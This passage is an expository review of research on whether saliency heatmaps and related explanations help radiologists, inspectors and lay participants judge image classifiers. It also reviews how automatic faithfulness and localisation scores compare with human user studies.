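Heatmaps are harder to check on lung scans than on circuit boards. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) showed 36 radiologists occlusion maps from a real lung cancer model for 20 CT scans. The radiologists, who had 11.5 years of experience on average, were asked to describe the important areas in the words they would use in a report. They marked 41 areas but agreed on the basic label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", for only 5. Agreement was almost perfect mainly for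 blood vessels, which are not what cancer screening is meant to find.

The maps were least helpful when the model was wrong, which is when a doctor would need them most. The model had wrongly classified three of the benign scans as malignant. Most radiologists labelled the highlighted areas in these scans as nodules, and they used words that suggest cancer, such as "spiculated" or "lobulated", more often than for the benign scans that the model had classified correctly. The highlights therefore gave them little reason to rule out cancer. Gandomkar and colleagues didn't ask for a diagnosis or include a group without maps, so their study can't show how many wrong predictions the radiologists would have accepted. It does suggest why the factory workers could overrule the AI so reliably when the radiologists could not.

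The gain may also shrink when clinicians know that the AI is sometimes badly wrong. Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which explanations improved accuracy by only 1.5 points over AI without explanations. Its participants had also seen explanations from a systematically biased AI, which may have made them trust the unbiased one less. Hospitals can't promise their staff that a classifier is free of bias, so they may see a gain closer to this smaller one.

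### From archived images to daily work

All of these experiments used archived images, and none tracked what happened to the patients or products afterwards. They also left out much of what clinicians normally have. The mammography readers had no clinical information about the patients, and half of them found the task harder than their usual work. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment spent about 10 seconds on each image. In the radiography study, 43 per cent of participants used a mobile phone and only 3 per cent used a diagnostic workstation, which may be one reason for their low accuracy.

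Some recently published studies tested older technology. Rainey and colleagues published in 2025 but collected their data in 2021, and the ultrasound study, also published in 2025, used two older convolutional networks, Xception and ResNet50V2.

Medical test sets, like the balanced set for the bird study, often contain more disease and more AI errors than everyday work does. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025) describes a test for early diabetic retinopathy with 60 photographs, two-thirds of which showed disease. The researchers chose 20 photographs for each of three grades so that the AI was right on exactly 15 in each grade. Each reader therefore saw 15 wrong predictions, spread evenly over the grades. That is three times as many as in either experiment by Senoner and colleagues, which makes the design good for studying how doctors respond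 to AI mistakes.

The benefit of heatmaps in the factory experiment can depend heavily on the share of defective boards, which was 14 per cent in the test. If only one board in 1,000 were defective and the workers behaved as they did in the test, heatmaps would barely change the number of defects found, because there would be only one to find in every 1,000 boards. But at the published rates, workers with only the score would reject about 48 good boards out of 1,000, and workers with heatmaps about 4, so the main benefit would be less waste. Workers who hardly ever see a defect may also stop looking carefully, with or without a heatmap, and a 35-minute test can't measure that.

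A hospital or factory that already uses AI could test, with little extra effort, whether heatmaps help its staff make fewer errors. It could keep showing the AI's scores, show the heatmaps only in randomly chosen weeks, and compare the missed cases and false alarms that later tests confirm.

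## Whether automatic scores can replace participants

An experiment with radiologists or factory inspectors can take months to arrange and usually covers only one or two kinds of heatmap, whereas a computer can score the maps of ten attribution methods on thousands of images overnight. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) write that automatic scores also avoid participants' individual biases, and that some researchers hope the scores can replace at least some user studies.

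Saving money is a weaker reason for using automatic scores. One of the Grad-CAM studies in *HIVE* cost $70 for 50 participants, and Colin and colleagues say testing one method on one classifier costs about $50. But designing the task and its screens takes more time and expertise than most developers have, and someone who changes an attribution method every day can't wait for new participants each time.

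### Faithfulness scores

A faithfulness score measures how far the highlighted pixels drive the classifier's output. The deletion score blacks out the hottest pixels first, then the next hottest, and tracks how fast the probability of the class falls. If $x_0$ is the original image and $x_k$ is the image after $k$ of $n$ equal steps, the score is the area under that curve:

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{P_c(x_{k-1}) + P_c(x_k)}{2}$$

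A low score is good because it means the top-ranked pixels mattered most. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the top-ranked pixels first. The formula is the same, but a good map gets a high score.

In an invented example, a classifier assigns a probability of 0.80 to "herring gull" for a photograph of a gull on a post, mostly because of the post. Four equal patches of the photograph contain the bill, the wing, the post and the water. One heatmap ranks the patches by importance as post, bill, wing, water, and another as bill, wing, post, water.

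| Patches removed | Probability, post ranked first | Probability, bill ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion score | 0.21 | 0.40 |

For the map with the post first, the averages of neighbouring values are 0.55, 0.20, 0.075 and 0.025, and their mean is 0.21. This map should get the better score because the classifier relies on the post.

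Deletion assumes that the classifier responds sensibly to a photograph with parts removed. If a network's training images included no gulls with black rectangles across them, it may lower its probability simply because the picture is unfamiliar. Colin and colleagues also relay the criticism that these scores favour methods that use the same filling internally. For instance, occlusion maps made with grey squares would have an advantage in a deletion test that paints pixels grey.

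Removal with retraining, known as ROAR, deals with the strange pictures by training new classifiers on them. The researcher removes the hottest $t$ per cent of every training and test image, retrains the network and measures its accuracy $A(t)$:

$$\text{Drop}(t) = A(0) - A(t)$$

A large drop suggests the maps marked pixels that carry information about the class. But the retrained classifier isn't the one the maps explain. If the original network identified gulls by their bills, a network trained on gulls without bills might learn to use their legs. The drop would then be small even though the maps were right. ROAR also requires a new round of training for every method and every value of $t$. It scores a method as a whole, so it can't assess an individual map.

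Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels, so changing a map's colours or contrast without changing that order does not affect its score. Such changes can determine whether a person can read the map.

A map can score well on faithfulness even if its maker never used the classifier. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues in which maps of people's eye movements were more faithful to a network than maps from four attribution methods. The network presumably relied on the same regions that people look at.

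### Localisation scores

A localisation score compares the map with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its hottest point lies inside the box. Intersection over union, or IoU, first applies a threshold to the map and then compares the remaining area $H$ with the box $B$:

$$\text{Pointing game} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap B|}{|H \cup B|}$$

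Weakly supervised localisation removes the parts of the heatmap below a threshold, draws a box around the remaining area, and counts the map as correct if the intersection over union (IoU) of this box and the human-drawn box is above 0.5. The energy-based pointing game needs no threshold because it measures the share of the map's total heat that falls inside the human-drawn box.

Suppose the box around the gull covers the patches with the bill and the wing, and the threshold keeps the two hottest patches. The map with the bill first scores a hit in the pointing game and has an IoU of 1. The map with the post first scores a miss and has an IoU of one patch out of three, or 0.33. The localisation scores therefore reverse the ranking from the deletion test and give a lower result to the map that correctly shows the fault.

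These scores are based on the assumption that the classifier relies on the object itself. They can't distinguish a map that explains the classifier from one that only locates the object, so a program such as PoolNet, which produced the control heatmaps in the 2021 verification experiment, could score well. IoU also depends on the threshold. Researchers often choose the threshold that gives each method its best score, while a study participant may see the whole coloured map.

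### Comparisons image by image

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* correlates three localisation scores for each heatmap with the accuracy of the people who saw it in that verification experiment, for correctly labelled photographs. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for weakly supervised localisation. For Grad-CAM on dogs and for extremal perturbation on both sets of images, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.07. People often answered correctly even when the map barely overlapped the object.

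A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy between images. The true correlation could be stronger, because each image received only about two answers per display. If people's underlying accuracy varied between images with a standard deviation of 15 points, two answers per image would make a true correlation of 0.36 look like 0.22. Even a correlation of 0.36 would predict poorly whether a particular map will help.

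The test also left out every wrong label, because a localisation score needs a box for the class that the map explains, and ImageNet has boxes only for the true class. On the remaining photographs, the right answer was always to accept the label. A positive correlation could therefore mean that well-placed maps persuade people to accept the label, which would be harmful whenever the label is wrong.

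*HIVE* included a similar analysis for Grad-CAM with the pointing game, its energy-based version and IoU. In the agreement task, the correlation between localisation quality and participants' confidence in the prediction was near zero. In the distinction task, the scores had no meaningful relation to people's choices. The agreement result gives no direct evidence about accuracy, but it suggests that a map's position on the object had little to do with how convincing people found it, at least when they didn't know the class name. Most maps of the bird photographs may have fallen on the bird, which would leave too little variation in the scores for a strong correlation.

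### Comparisons between methods

Averaging over many images removes much of this noise but leaves very few methods to compare. Colin and colleagues plotted the Utility of their six attribution methods on each classifier against a faithfulness score, defined as 1 minus deletion. Faithfulness did not explain why the maps failed on the foxes. On the other two classifiers, some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. Colin and colleagues describe the relation as weak and perhaps inverse, and warn that focusing heavily on faithfulness may make methods less useful.

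Six methods are too few to fully support that warning. With six points, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If the true correlation between faithfulness and Utility were 0.5, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in six. The Utility scores are also uncertain because the groups were small. The results show that faithfulness isn't a dependable guide to which of these six maps to show people, but they don't establish that more faithful maps are worse.

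Two other automatic measures did slightly better. One was the complexity of each map, which Colin and colleagues estimated from how much JPEG compression shrank it. For images of huskies and wolves, the simplest maps were the most useful, but the results for leaves were inconclusive.

The researchers explain the fox result by saying that the highlighted regions of the two species look too similar. They base this on LPIPS, an automatic measure that approximates human judgements of similarity. Across the three classifiers, the more alike the regions looked, the less the maps helped. Unlike deletion and IoU, LPIPS takes account of the image inside the highlighted region. But much of the pattern comes from the difference between the foxes and the other two pairs of classes, so testing it properly would take many more pairs.

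### Recognising scenes from fragments

Even when people do the same task as the classifier, automatic scores may not predict which attribution methods help them most. Müller and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Lu and colleagues in which people classified images from the parts that four methods had selected. People were more accurate with connected regions than with scattered pixels, but the ranking of the methods by human accuracy didn't match the ranking by automatic faithfulness scores.

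In their own experiments, Müller and colleagues showed people a word such as "lighthouse", then a photograph with all but 5 per cent blacked out, and asked whether the visible fragment matched the word. Grad-CAM selected some of the fragments, and XRAI, which combines Integrated Gradients with a division of the image into regions, selected others. The rest came from 25 earlier participants, who had either looked at the relevant areas while an eye tracker recorded their gaze or drawn around those areas.

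The second experiment had 24 participants. When the word was wrong, it named a similar kind of scene, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse, so people couldn't reject it from general colours and textures alone. The table gives their error rates.

| Source of the fragment | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Drawings | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
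| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% |

Grad-CAM did badly on objects, often because it selected the bottom of a lighthouse or windmill instead of the more recognisable top. XRAI did badly on indoor scenes, where it tended to select features that could belong to many rooms, such as a window or a dark computer screen.

Müller and colleagues then gave the same fragments to the ResNet-152 whose decisions the maps explained. Grad-CAM and XRAI fragments were each easy to classify in largely the same cases for the network as for the participants. This test resembles an insertion score that stops at 5 per cent of the image, so an automatic score predicted human performance here. The network's results did not match the participants' for fragments that people had chosen, so its accuracy would have been a poor guide to whether those fragments were better than Grad-CAM's.

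This is the most favourable result for automatic scores, largely because of the task. The participants and the network both had to recognise a scene from the same few pixels, whereas people in a verification task see the whole photograph and already know the label.

### Estimating a classifier's accuracy

Kares and colleagues compared three attribution methods (Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation, which mostly highlights edges) on seven automatic scores and on how well people understood the classifier. The 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology, and each saw maps from only one method.

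In each of 12 rounds, participants studied three photographs of one ImageNet class alongside their saliency maps. They then estimated what percentage of photographs of that class a ResNet50 labels correctly, and predicted which of six more photographs it would label correctly. The table shows these results with the automatic scores. Monotonicity, another faithfulness score, measures whether the class probability rises in line with the map's values as pixels are restored. Sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly.

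| Measure | Better if | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimated accuracy | lower | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | lower | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion | higher | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Deletion | lower | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Monotonicity | higher | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Energy-based pointing game | higher | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
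| Sensitivity | lower | 0.91 | 1.67 | 0.90 |

Participants shown Grad-CAM heatmaps estimated accuracy significantly better than the other two groups, but guided backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven automatic scores (the two not in the table measure how concise a map is). A developer who chose the method with the most best scores would have chosen the wrong one for this task. Participants' ratings of trust and satisfaction wouldn't have helped either, because they didn't differ significantly between the groups.

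Every group had maps, so the experiment can't show whether any of the methods helped. Grad-CAM may also have benefited from its display, because its maps lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's maps showed the photograph only faintly and guided backpropagation's maps had no photograph behind them. However, every group also saw the original photograph directly above the map.

Kares and colleagues also tested whether better scores went with better estimates within each group. Of the 21 combinations of score and method, 12 gave significant results, five in the expected direction and seven in the opposite one. Deletion and the energy-based pointing game did best, each with significant results in the expected direction for two methods and none in the opposite. With Grad-CAM, estimates were about 3 points closer to the truth when a map had an extra fifth of its heat inside the object's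 box.

Two of the seven contrary results may come from reading a score backwards. Kares and colleagues treat a low "sparseness" value as a sign of a concise map, so they rank Grad-CAM's broad blobs as the most concise and guided backpropagation's thin lines as the least. Their entropy-based measure of conciseness puts the three methods in the reverse order. If high sparseness means that the heat is concentrated in few pixels, the two results are in the expected direction.

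A more serious problem is that all 21 results depend on the same 12 classes. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, so it treated hundreds of answers about 12 sets of photographs almost as separate pieces of evidence. Differences in difficulty between classes could also produce a misleading correlation. If most people guess about 75 per cent for every class, they will be nearly right about fairly easy classes and far off for the hardest ones. If maps also fall on the object more often in easy classes, good localisation will correlate with good estimates even if nobody has learned anything from the maps.

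### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

For medical images, experts can draw the reference region. A benchmark for chest X-rays covers ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, in 668 images from 500 patients. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others outlined the same findings to show how closely an expert can be expected to match the reference.

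Of seven attribution methods, Grad-CAM generally came closest to the reference outlines. Averaged over the findings, its IoU was still 24 per cent lower than the three radiologists', and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29 per cent lower. The gap in IoU was widest for lung lesions, at 76 per cent, and the maps generally did worst on small or irregularly shaped findings. On two findings, though, Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists. The radiologists' highest average IoU was only 0.72, for enlarged hearts, partly because experts draw boundaries differently.

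Overlap can be poor because the classifier uses the wrong part of the image and the map shows this correctly, or because the classifier uses the right part and the map fails to show it. The method's low resolution can also reduce overlap. The network was very good at recognising devices such as tubes and pacemakers, but the average IoU for them was only 0.16. A 14 by 14 grid stretched over an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide has cells more than 140 pixels across, so it can't trace a thin tube.

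The benchmark provides no evidence about clinicians' decisions, because nobody made a diagnosis with the maps. A blob that covers a lesion and twice as much healthy tissue has an IoU of only 0.33, but it could still help a radiologist who only needs to know which part of the lung to check again. A perfect outline of a harmless nodule could mislead the same radiologist if the classifier labelled it malignant. The main results also cover only X-rays that showed the finding, so they leave out healthy patients, for whom heatmaps increased over-diagnosis in the retinopathy study.

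The benchmark results support the suspicion that good localisation is partly due to easy images. Overlap tended to be greater when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.29 over all findings.

### Which score answers which question

Automatic scores remain necessary because a user study can't establish that a heatmap accurately shows what the classifier relied on. Suppose a classifier labels a ring-billed gull "herring gull" because it relies on a post in the photo. A bird expert could circle the black band on the gull's bill, and the circle might help people reject the label more than any real heatmap would. It would still be a false account of how the classifier chose the label. A developer who cared only about human accuracy might choose the circle, but an engineer looking for faults in the classifier couldn't use it.

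Forward prediction comes closer to testing whether a map is true, because a false map should lead people to wrong predictions. But a poor result may mean either that the map is false or that people couldn't read it. Colin and colleagues point out that a list of all the network's parameters would be entirely faithful and no use to anyone. Deletion and insertion can help tell these two explanations apart. If a map does badly on both tests with several ways of filling in the missing pixels, the developer has good reason to fix or drop the method before recruiting anyone. Good scores show only that the map is worth testing on people.

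ROAR suits questions about the data, such as whether the highlighted regions contain class information that the rest of the image lacks. The pointing game suits displays meant to direct someone's eyes to a spot, such as an empty socket on a circuit board. IoU is useful when the extent of the region matters, as when a surgeon needs the border of a tumour. To test whether a map reveals a spurious cue, researchers can draw the box around the cue instead of the object, so that a map centred on the cue scores well.

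Existing experiments are too small to show whether any of these scores could also predict how much a map helps people. Researchers would need about 29 attribution methods to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between a score and human performance. They could use fewer if they spoiled good maps to different degrees, which would spread the scores over a much wider range. They would also need wrong labels among the test images and many answers about each image.

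## Why heatmaps help with some tasks and not others

Heatmaps helped people predict the decisions of a classifier that separated huskies from wolves, but not one that separated kit foxes from red foxes, and the faithfulness of the maps didn't explain the difference. The leading explanation is that a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it looks like. Heatmaps should therefore help when people don't know where to look, and fail when the evidence for both classes is in the same regions and differs only in appearance.

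### Where the evidence is and what it looks like

If a classifier labels an animal a wolf whenever there is snow behind it, a heatmap that highlights the snow shows almost the whole rule. If another classifier distinguishes two species of fox, the heatmaps may highlight the ears for both. Colin and colleagues point out that someone who knows the ears matter still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to a pointed tip, a round one or a broad base. Every new photograph of a fox shows ears, so knowing that the classifier uses them doesn't help anyone predict the label.

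To test this idea, they took the patches that each attribution method ranked most important and measured how alike the patches from the two classes looked. They used LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which runs two patches through a neural network and compares the network's internal responses. They subtracted the result from 1, so that a high score means the patches look alike. The table averages their published figures over the six attribution methods.

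| Classes | Similarity of highlighted patches | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Husky and wolf | 0.29 | 1.17 |
| Two leaf families | 0.34 | 1.10 |
| Kit fox and red fox | 0.39 | 0.95 |

Across all 18 combinations of method and class pair, the correlation between similarity and Utility is about −0.75, so maps that highlighted similar-looking patches tended to help less.

This is only suggestive, because most of the correlation comes from differences between the three pairs of classes, and three pairs would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. The pairs also differed in other ways. The husky classifier followed one simple rule, but the fox classifier was a generally accurate network and may not have followed any rule that people could learn from 15 pictures. The lack of such a rule would explain the failure with foxes just as well as the similarity of their ears does.

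Within the husky experiment, the correlation across the six methods is about −0.97, which is unlikely to be chance. But the animals and the classifier were the same for every method, so the similarity score varied only because the methods highlighted different places. A method that marked the background would have highlighted patches of snow for one class and grass for the other, which look very different. The correlation probably arose because people learned more from maps that marked the background clearly, and it doesn't show that maps fail when the classes differ in "what".

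The leaves don't fit the explanation well. Both families have veins and edges, so people had to work out how these differed, yet several kinds of heatmap helped. The patches highlighted by Integrated Gradients looked more alike (0.41) than those from any method on the foxes, but the method still improved people's predictions significantly. Perhaps once people know to look at the veins, they can see the difference by comparing a few highlighted leaves. With foxes, most people would look at the face anyway, so highlighting it adds little.

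The size of the evidence also matters, which may be why gradient saliency helped more with leaves than with huskies and wolves, while Grad-CAM did the opposite. Colin and colleagues suggest that gradient saliency breaks up a large area, such as a snowy background, into scattered dots that viewers can mistake for many small features. Grad-CAM's broad blobs suit a background but are too coarse to pick out a leaf vein. So a map can fail to show even where the evidence is if its resolution doesn't suit the evidence.

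### Whether people can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues instead that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. This theory covers all AI advice. Müller notes that the paper's review included at most two or three image classification studies, so the theory needs to be tested separately for heatmaps.

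The experiments with factory workers and radiologists fit the idea that heatmaps help when people can easily check what they highlight. Heatmaps made only the factory workers better at overruling wrong predictions, and they were inspecting circuit boards, where a highlighted fault is easy to confirm.

The two explanations often lead to the same expectation, but they differ in two situations.

| Highlighted regions of the two classes | Can the viewer check the label? | Expected if location is what matters | Expected if checking is what matters |
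|---|---|---|---|
| Look different | Yes | Map helps | Map helps |
| Look different | No | Map helps | Map doesn't help |
| Look alike | Yes | Map doesn't help | Map helps |
| Look alike | No | Map doesn't help | Map doesn't help |

For the second row of the table, suppose a classifier separates two species of mushroom by whether they grow on wood or in grass. Someone who knows nothing about mushrooms could learn this rule from the heatmaps and predict the classifier's next label, but still couldn't tell whether a particular label was right. For the third row, suppose the bird app highlights the bill for both herring gulls and ring-billed gulls. A volunteer who knows that ring-billed gulls have a black band on the bill can check the label by looking there, and the heatmap may remind her to.

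No experiment described here tests the two explanations against each other, and each may be right about different tasks. In the leaf experiment, people couldn't check which family a leaf belonged to, but the maps still helped them predict the classifier's output. So people don't need to be able to verify a classifier's answers when their task is to understand what it does. Fok and Weld write about people deciding whether to take an AI's advice, which is the task where heatmaps have done worst.

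Fok and Weld also distinguish between judging people's reliance on an AI by its outcome and judging it by the strategy behind it. This helps explain how a map can be useful even when it doesn't verify the label. If a map highlights snow, the viewer still can't tell from it whether the animal is a wolf, but she has a good reason to distrust the classifier on snowy photographs in general. Her strategy can be sensible even though it will lead her to reject some correct labels.

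The bird team could test the third row by giving half of its volunteers a drawing of the black band and showing heatmaps to half of each group. If the heatmaps helped only the volunteers who had the drawing, the ability to check would be the better explanation.

### Learning a category from heatmaps

In category learning, the teacher supplies the right answer, so learners have nothing to verify. They also see several examples of each class, which gives them a chance to work out what matters in the regions a heatmap highlights. If the reasoning so far is right, heatmaps should work fairly well for this task.

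Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, built a teaching system that highlights the parts of an image responsible for its class label. On difficult categories, its learners did better on average in a later test than learners taught with existing methods, which typically give only the label as feedback. The system also models how learners take in the highlights, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the highlights themselves.

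*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) compared an ordinary heatmap with a counterfactual explanation for teaching people to tell two species of bird apart. Participants trained on nine photographs and were then tested on five more. One group's training feedback included no explanation, and another's included a Grad-CAM map of the region most important for the predicted species. A third group saw a counterfactual explanation, which picks out a region of the photograph and a region of a bird from the other species, chosen so that replacing the first with the second would push the network towards the other species.

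| Explanation during training | Correct answers in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 71.09% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.29% |
| Counterfactual | 78.77% |

This order fits the "where and what" explanation, because the counterfactual display puts the two versions of the same feature side by side. But the differences are small. Grad-CAM's advantage over no explanation is about one extra correct answer for every six people. Goyal and colleagues report that the counterfactual group beat the group without explanations at an 87 per cent confidence level and beat the Grad-CAM group at 51 per cent, both short of the usual 95 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3.2-point benefit from Grad-CAM, they would have needed roughly 600 people per group.

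*SCOUT* (2020), a related method, shows the contrast between two classes in a single heatmap. If a learner mistakes one bird species for another, it computes the map from both classes, so the feedback addresses that specific mistake. An ordinary map for the correct species might highlight the whole head, including parts the two birds share.

Learners also pick up the classifier's faults. If a network recognised herring gulls by harbour posts, people learning from its heatmaps would learn to look at posts and would do badly on gulls in flight. Anyone designing a birdwatching course should therefore check the network for spurious cues first.

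### Concept images and boxes

Concept images are meant to show more directly what the network is responding to. The software searches a collection for images, or patches of images, that activate the network in much the same way as the image in question. For a kit fox, it might find ten ears from other photographs. If all ten are tall and pointed but differ in colour and angle, the viewer can infer that the shape matters.

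Fel and colleagues published a method of this kind in 2023, as did Achtibat and colleagues. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, cite Achtibat's paper and three others as evidence that concept-based explanations help people detect a classifier's biases. That list makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because one of the four papers, by Colin and colleagues, tested only heatmaps. Another, the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, did compare heatmaps with a concept-based method, TCAV, but TCAV doesn't show concept images. Judging by the median ratings, TCAV was no better than SmoothGrad at helping people tell the faulty dog classifier from the sound one.

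In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) added boxes to example images. Their software finds the region of the test photograph that was most important to the network, then searches the 50 most similar training images for a matching region that was also important. It draws a box around both regions. In the experiment, 163 people rated their agreement that a label was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each person rated 24 wrong labels, plus eight right ones as attention checks. Every label came with a similar training image, and each person saw boxes for half of the wrong labels.

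The boxes had little clear effect. The main reported result compares the average ratings of two different sets of 12 images, both with boxes (1.93 and 1.77), so it also reflects differences between the images. In a later analysis of four images whose wrong labels people found fairly plausible, boxes raised the average rating from 2.83 to 3.04 (one-tailed p = 0.036). The more usual two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.07.

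One of these images showed a pot pie decorated with lemons, which the network had labelled "lemon". Kenny and colleagues consider the higher rating reasonable, because the box shows that the network was responding to a real lemon. For someone whose job is to catch wrong labels, the higher rating would be a worse result. The study had no group with ordinary heatmaps, so it can't show whether boxes on two images work better than a coloured overlay on one.

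### Showing which regions are enough

A single heatmap also can't show that either of two regions would be enough for the label, such as either of two wheels for "car". Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, found that images often have more than one sufficient set of regions. They divided each image into 49 patches and searched for the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90 per cent of the network's original confidence. For about 80 per cent of ImageNet validation images, ten patches or fewer were enough. Their widest search found an average of almost two such sets per image when the sets couldn't overlap, and between four and five when they could share one patch.

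Their alternative to a heatmap is a structured attention graph. It starts with up to three of these sets, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Below each set, it shows how confidence changes as the software removes patches one at a time, until confidence is too low to be worth showing. In the car example, the graph would show each wheel as a separate starting point.

Sixty engineering students each used a graph, a Grad-CAM map or a map from I-GOS, another attribution method. For each of ten photographs, they saw two versions with different parts covered and predicted which one the network was more likely to give the original label. Random guessing would score 5 out of 10 on average.

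| Display | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 5.3 |
| I-GOS | 5.4 |
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 |

No other addition in this section improved on ordinary heatmaps by nearly as much. The heatmap groups did no better than guessing, even though the question was entirely about location. The missing information about combinations can explain that result, which the "where and what" explanation can't.

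The task favoured the graph, though. The graph stayed on the screen during the question and showed the network's confidence for various combinations of patches, which is very close to what students were asked. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. Another group without this feature scored lower but still beat both heatmap groups. The experiment shows that people can read the graph, but not that it helps them with new photographs or wrong labels. Students also took longer to use the graph than a heatmap.

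### Heatmaps for blurred images

Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) tried to repair the map itself in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*. They found that Grad-CAM maps shift when a photograph is blurred or has the wrong colours. On a blurred picture of a man with a fish, the area highlighted for "fish" moved from the fish to the man or the background, which might lead a viewer to reject a correct label.

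To prevent this, they trained a network on blurred images to predict the right label and to produce a map resembling the one an ordinary network produced for the sharp version of the same image. They report that people performed better with the corrected maps than with the drifting ones, and rated the corrected maps as more truthful and helpful.

The comparison is a fair test of one kind of heatmap against another, but "faithful" has an unusual meaning here. The researchers acknowledge that the drifting map shows what is important to the ordinary network in the blurred image. If that network is relying on the man, a highlight on the man is useful evidence of a fault, and a map that highlighted the fish instead would hide that fault. The corrected map is appropriate only for the retrained network, and only if retraining changed what the network relies on as well as how its maps look.

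### Sketches instead of colour

*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) replaced the heatmap with a line drawing. The software predicts which facial muscles have moved, locates the corresponding parts of the face and draws them with 24 strokes. The drawing can show that an eyebrow is raised, whereas a heatmap would show only a warm patch on the forehead.

In the main experiment, 176 people saw faces for 33 to 167 milliseconds and chose the expression from a list of six. They also reported which facial movements they had noticed. They did better at both tasks with sketches than with saliency maps, and longer viewing hardly made the saliency maps more useful.

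However, the saliency maps were shown without the photograph, so people saw only shapeless blobs. People did better with a photograph whose less important areas were masked out, but they still recalled fewer facial movements with it than with sketches. Comparing the masked photograph with the sketches is fairer, because people normally see a heatmap over an image.

The result is also better evidence about drawing than about explaining a classifier. At the shortest viewing time, people recognised expressions better from a simple outline of the face than from the photograph. Like a control heatmap, the outline contained no information about the classifier.

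Sketches could make wrong predictions more persuasive. For most of the drawing process, the software adjusts the strokes partly to match the predicted label. If the network mistakes a sad face for an angry one, the sketch could look angrier than the photograph. The effect may be small, because the label has much less weight than the photograph. The experiment didn't test for this effect, and Zhang and colleagues say they didn't measure whether people could find the network's errors.

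### When people misread concept images

An explanation that shows "what" can also fail because people draw the wrong conclusion from it. Müller and Klausing tested this with 59 people and a simulated AI that judged whether someone near a railway track was in danger. For each decision, participants saw the original picture and five concept images that had supposedly activated the AI in a similar way, then rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

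The AI had used any feature that stayed the same in all five concept images. Three features were relevant to danger: the person's distance from the track, the direction they faced and what they were doing. The background was irrelevant, so if it stayed the same in all five images, the AI was relying on something it should have ignored and might fail at another location. An instruction video had warned participants that concept images could be too similar and explained why this was a problem.

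| Feature | Average rating when it stayed the same | Average rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the track | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants rewarded the AI for using the relevant features, but they didn't mark it down for using the background. Only five of the 59 gave clearly higher ratings when the background varied, while 14 did so when it stayed the same. When the AI got the distance wrong, and its reliance on the background should have worried them most, participants on average preferred the background to stay the same.

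Müller and Klausing suggest that people replaced the hard question of what the AI had learned with the easier one of whether the pictures matched in ways that mattered for danger. They may have ignored the background because it didn't matter to them. The ratings don't show whether people overlooked the repeated background or noticed it and thought it harmless. The participants were also novices, and a railway safety engineer might have been more critical.

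The study had no heatmap condition, but a heatmap might have made this fault easier to see. It would have coloured the background of the original picture, whereas with the concept images people had to notice what was repeated across six pictures. People would still have had to realise that an AI judging danger shouldn't use the background.
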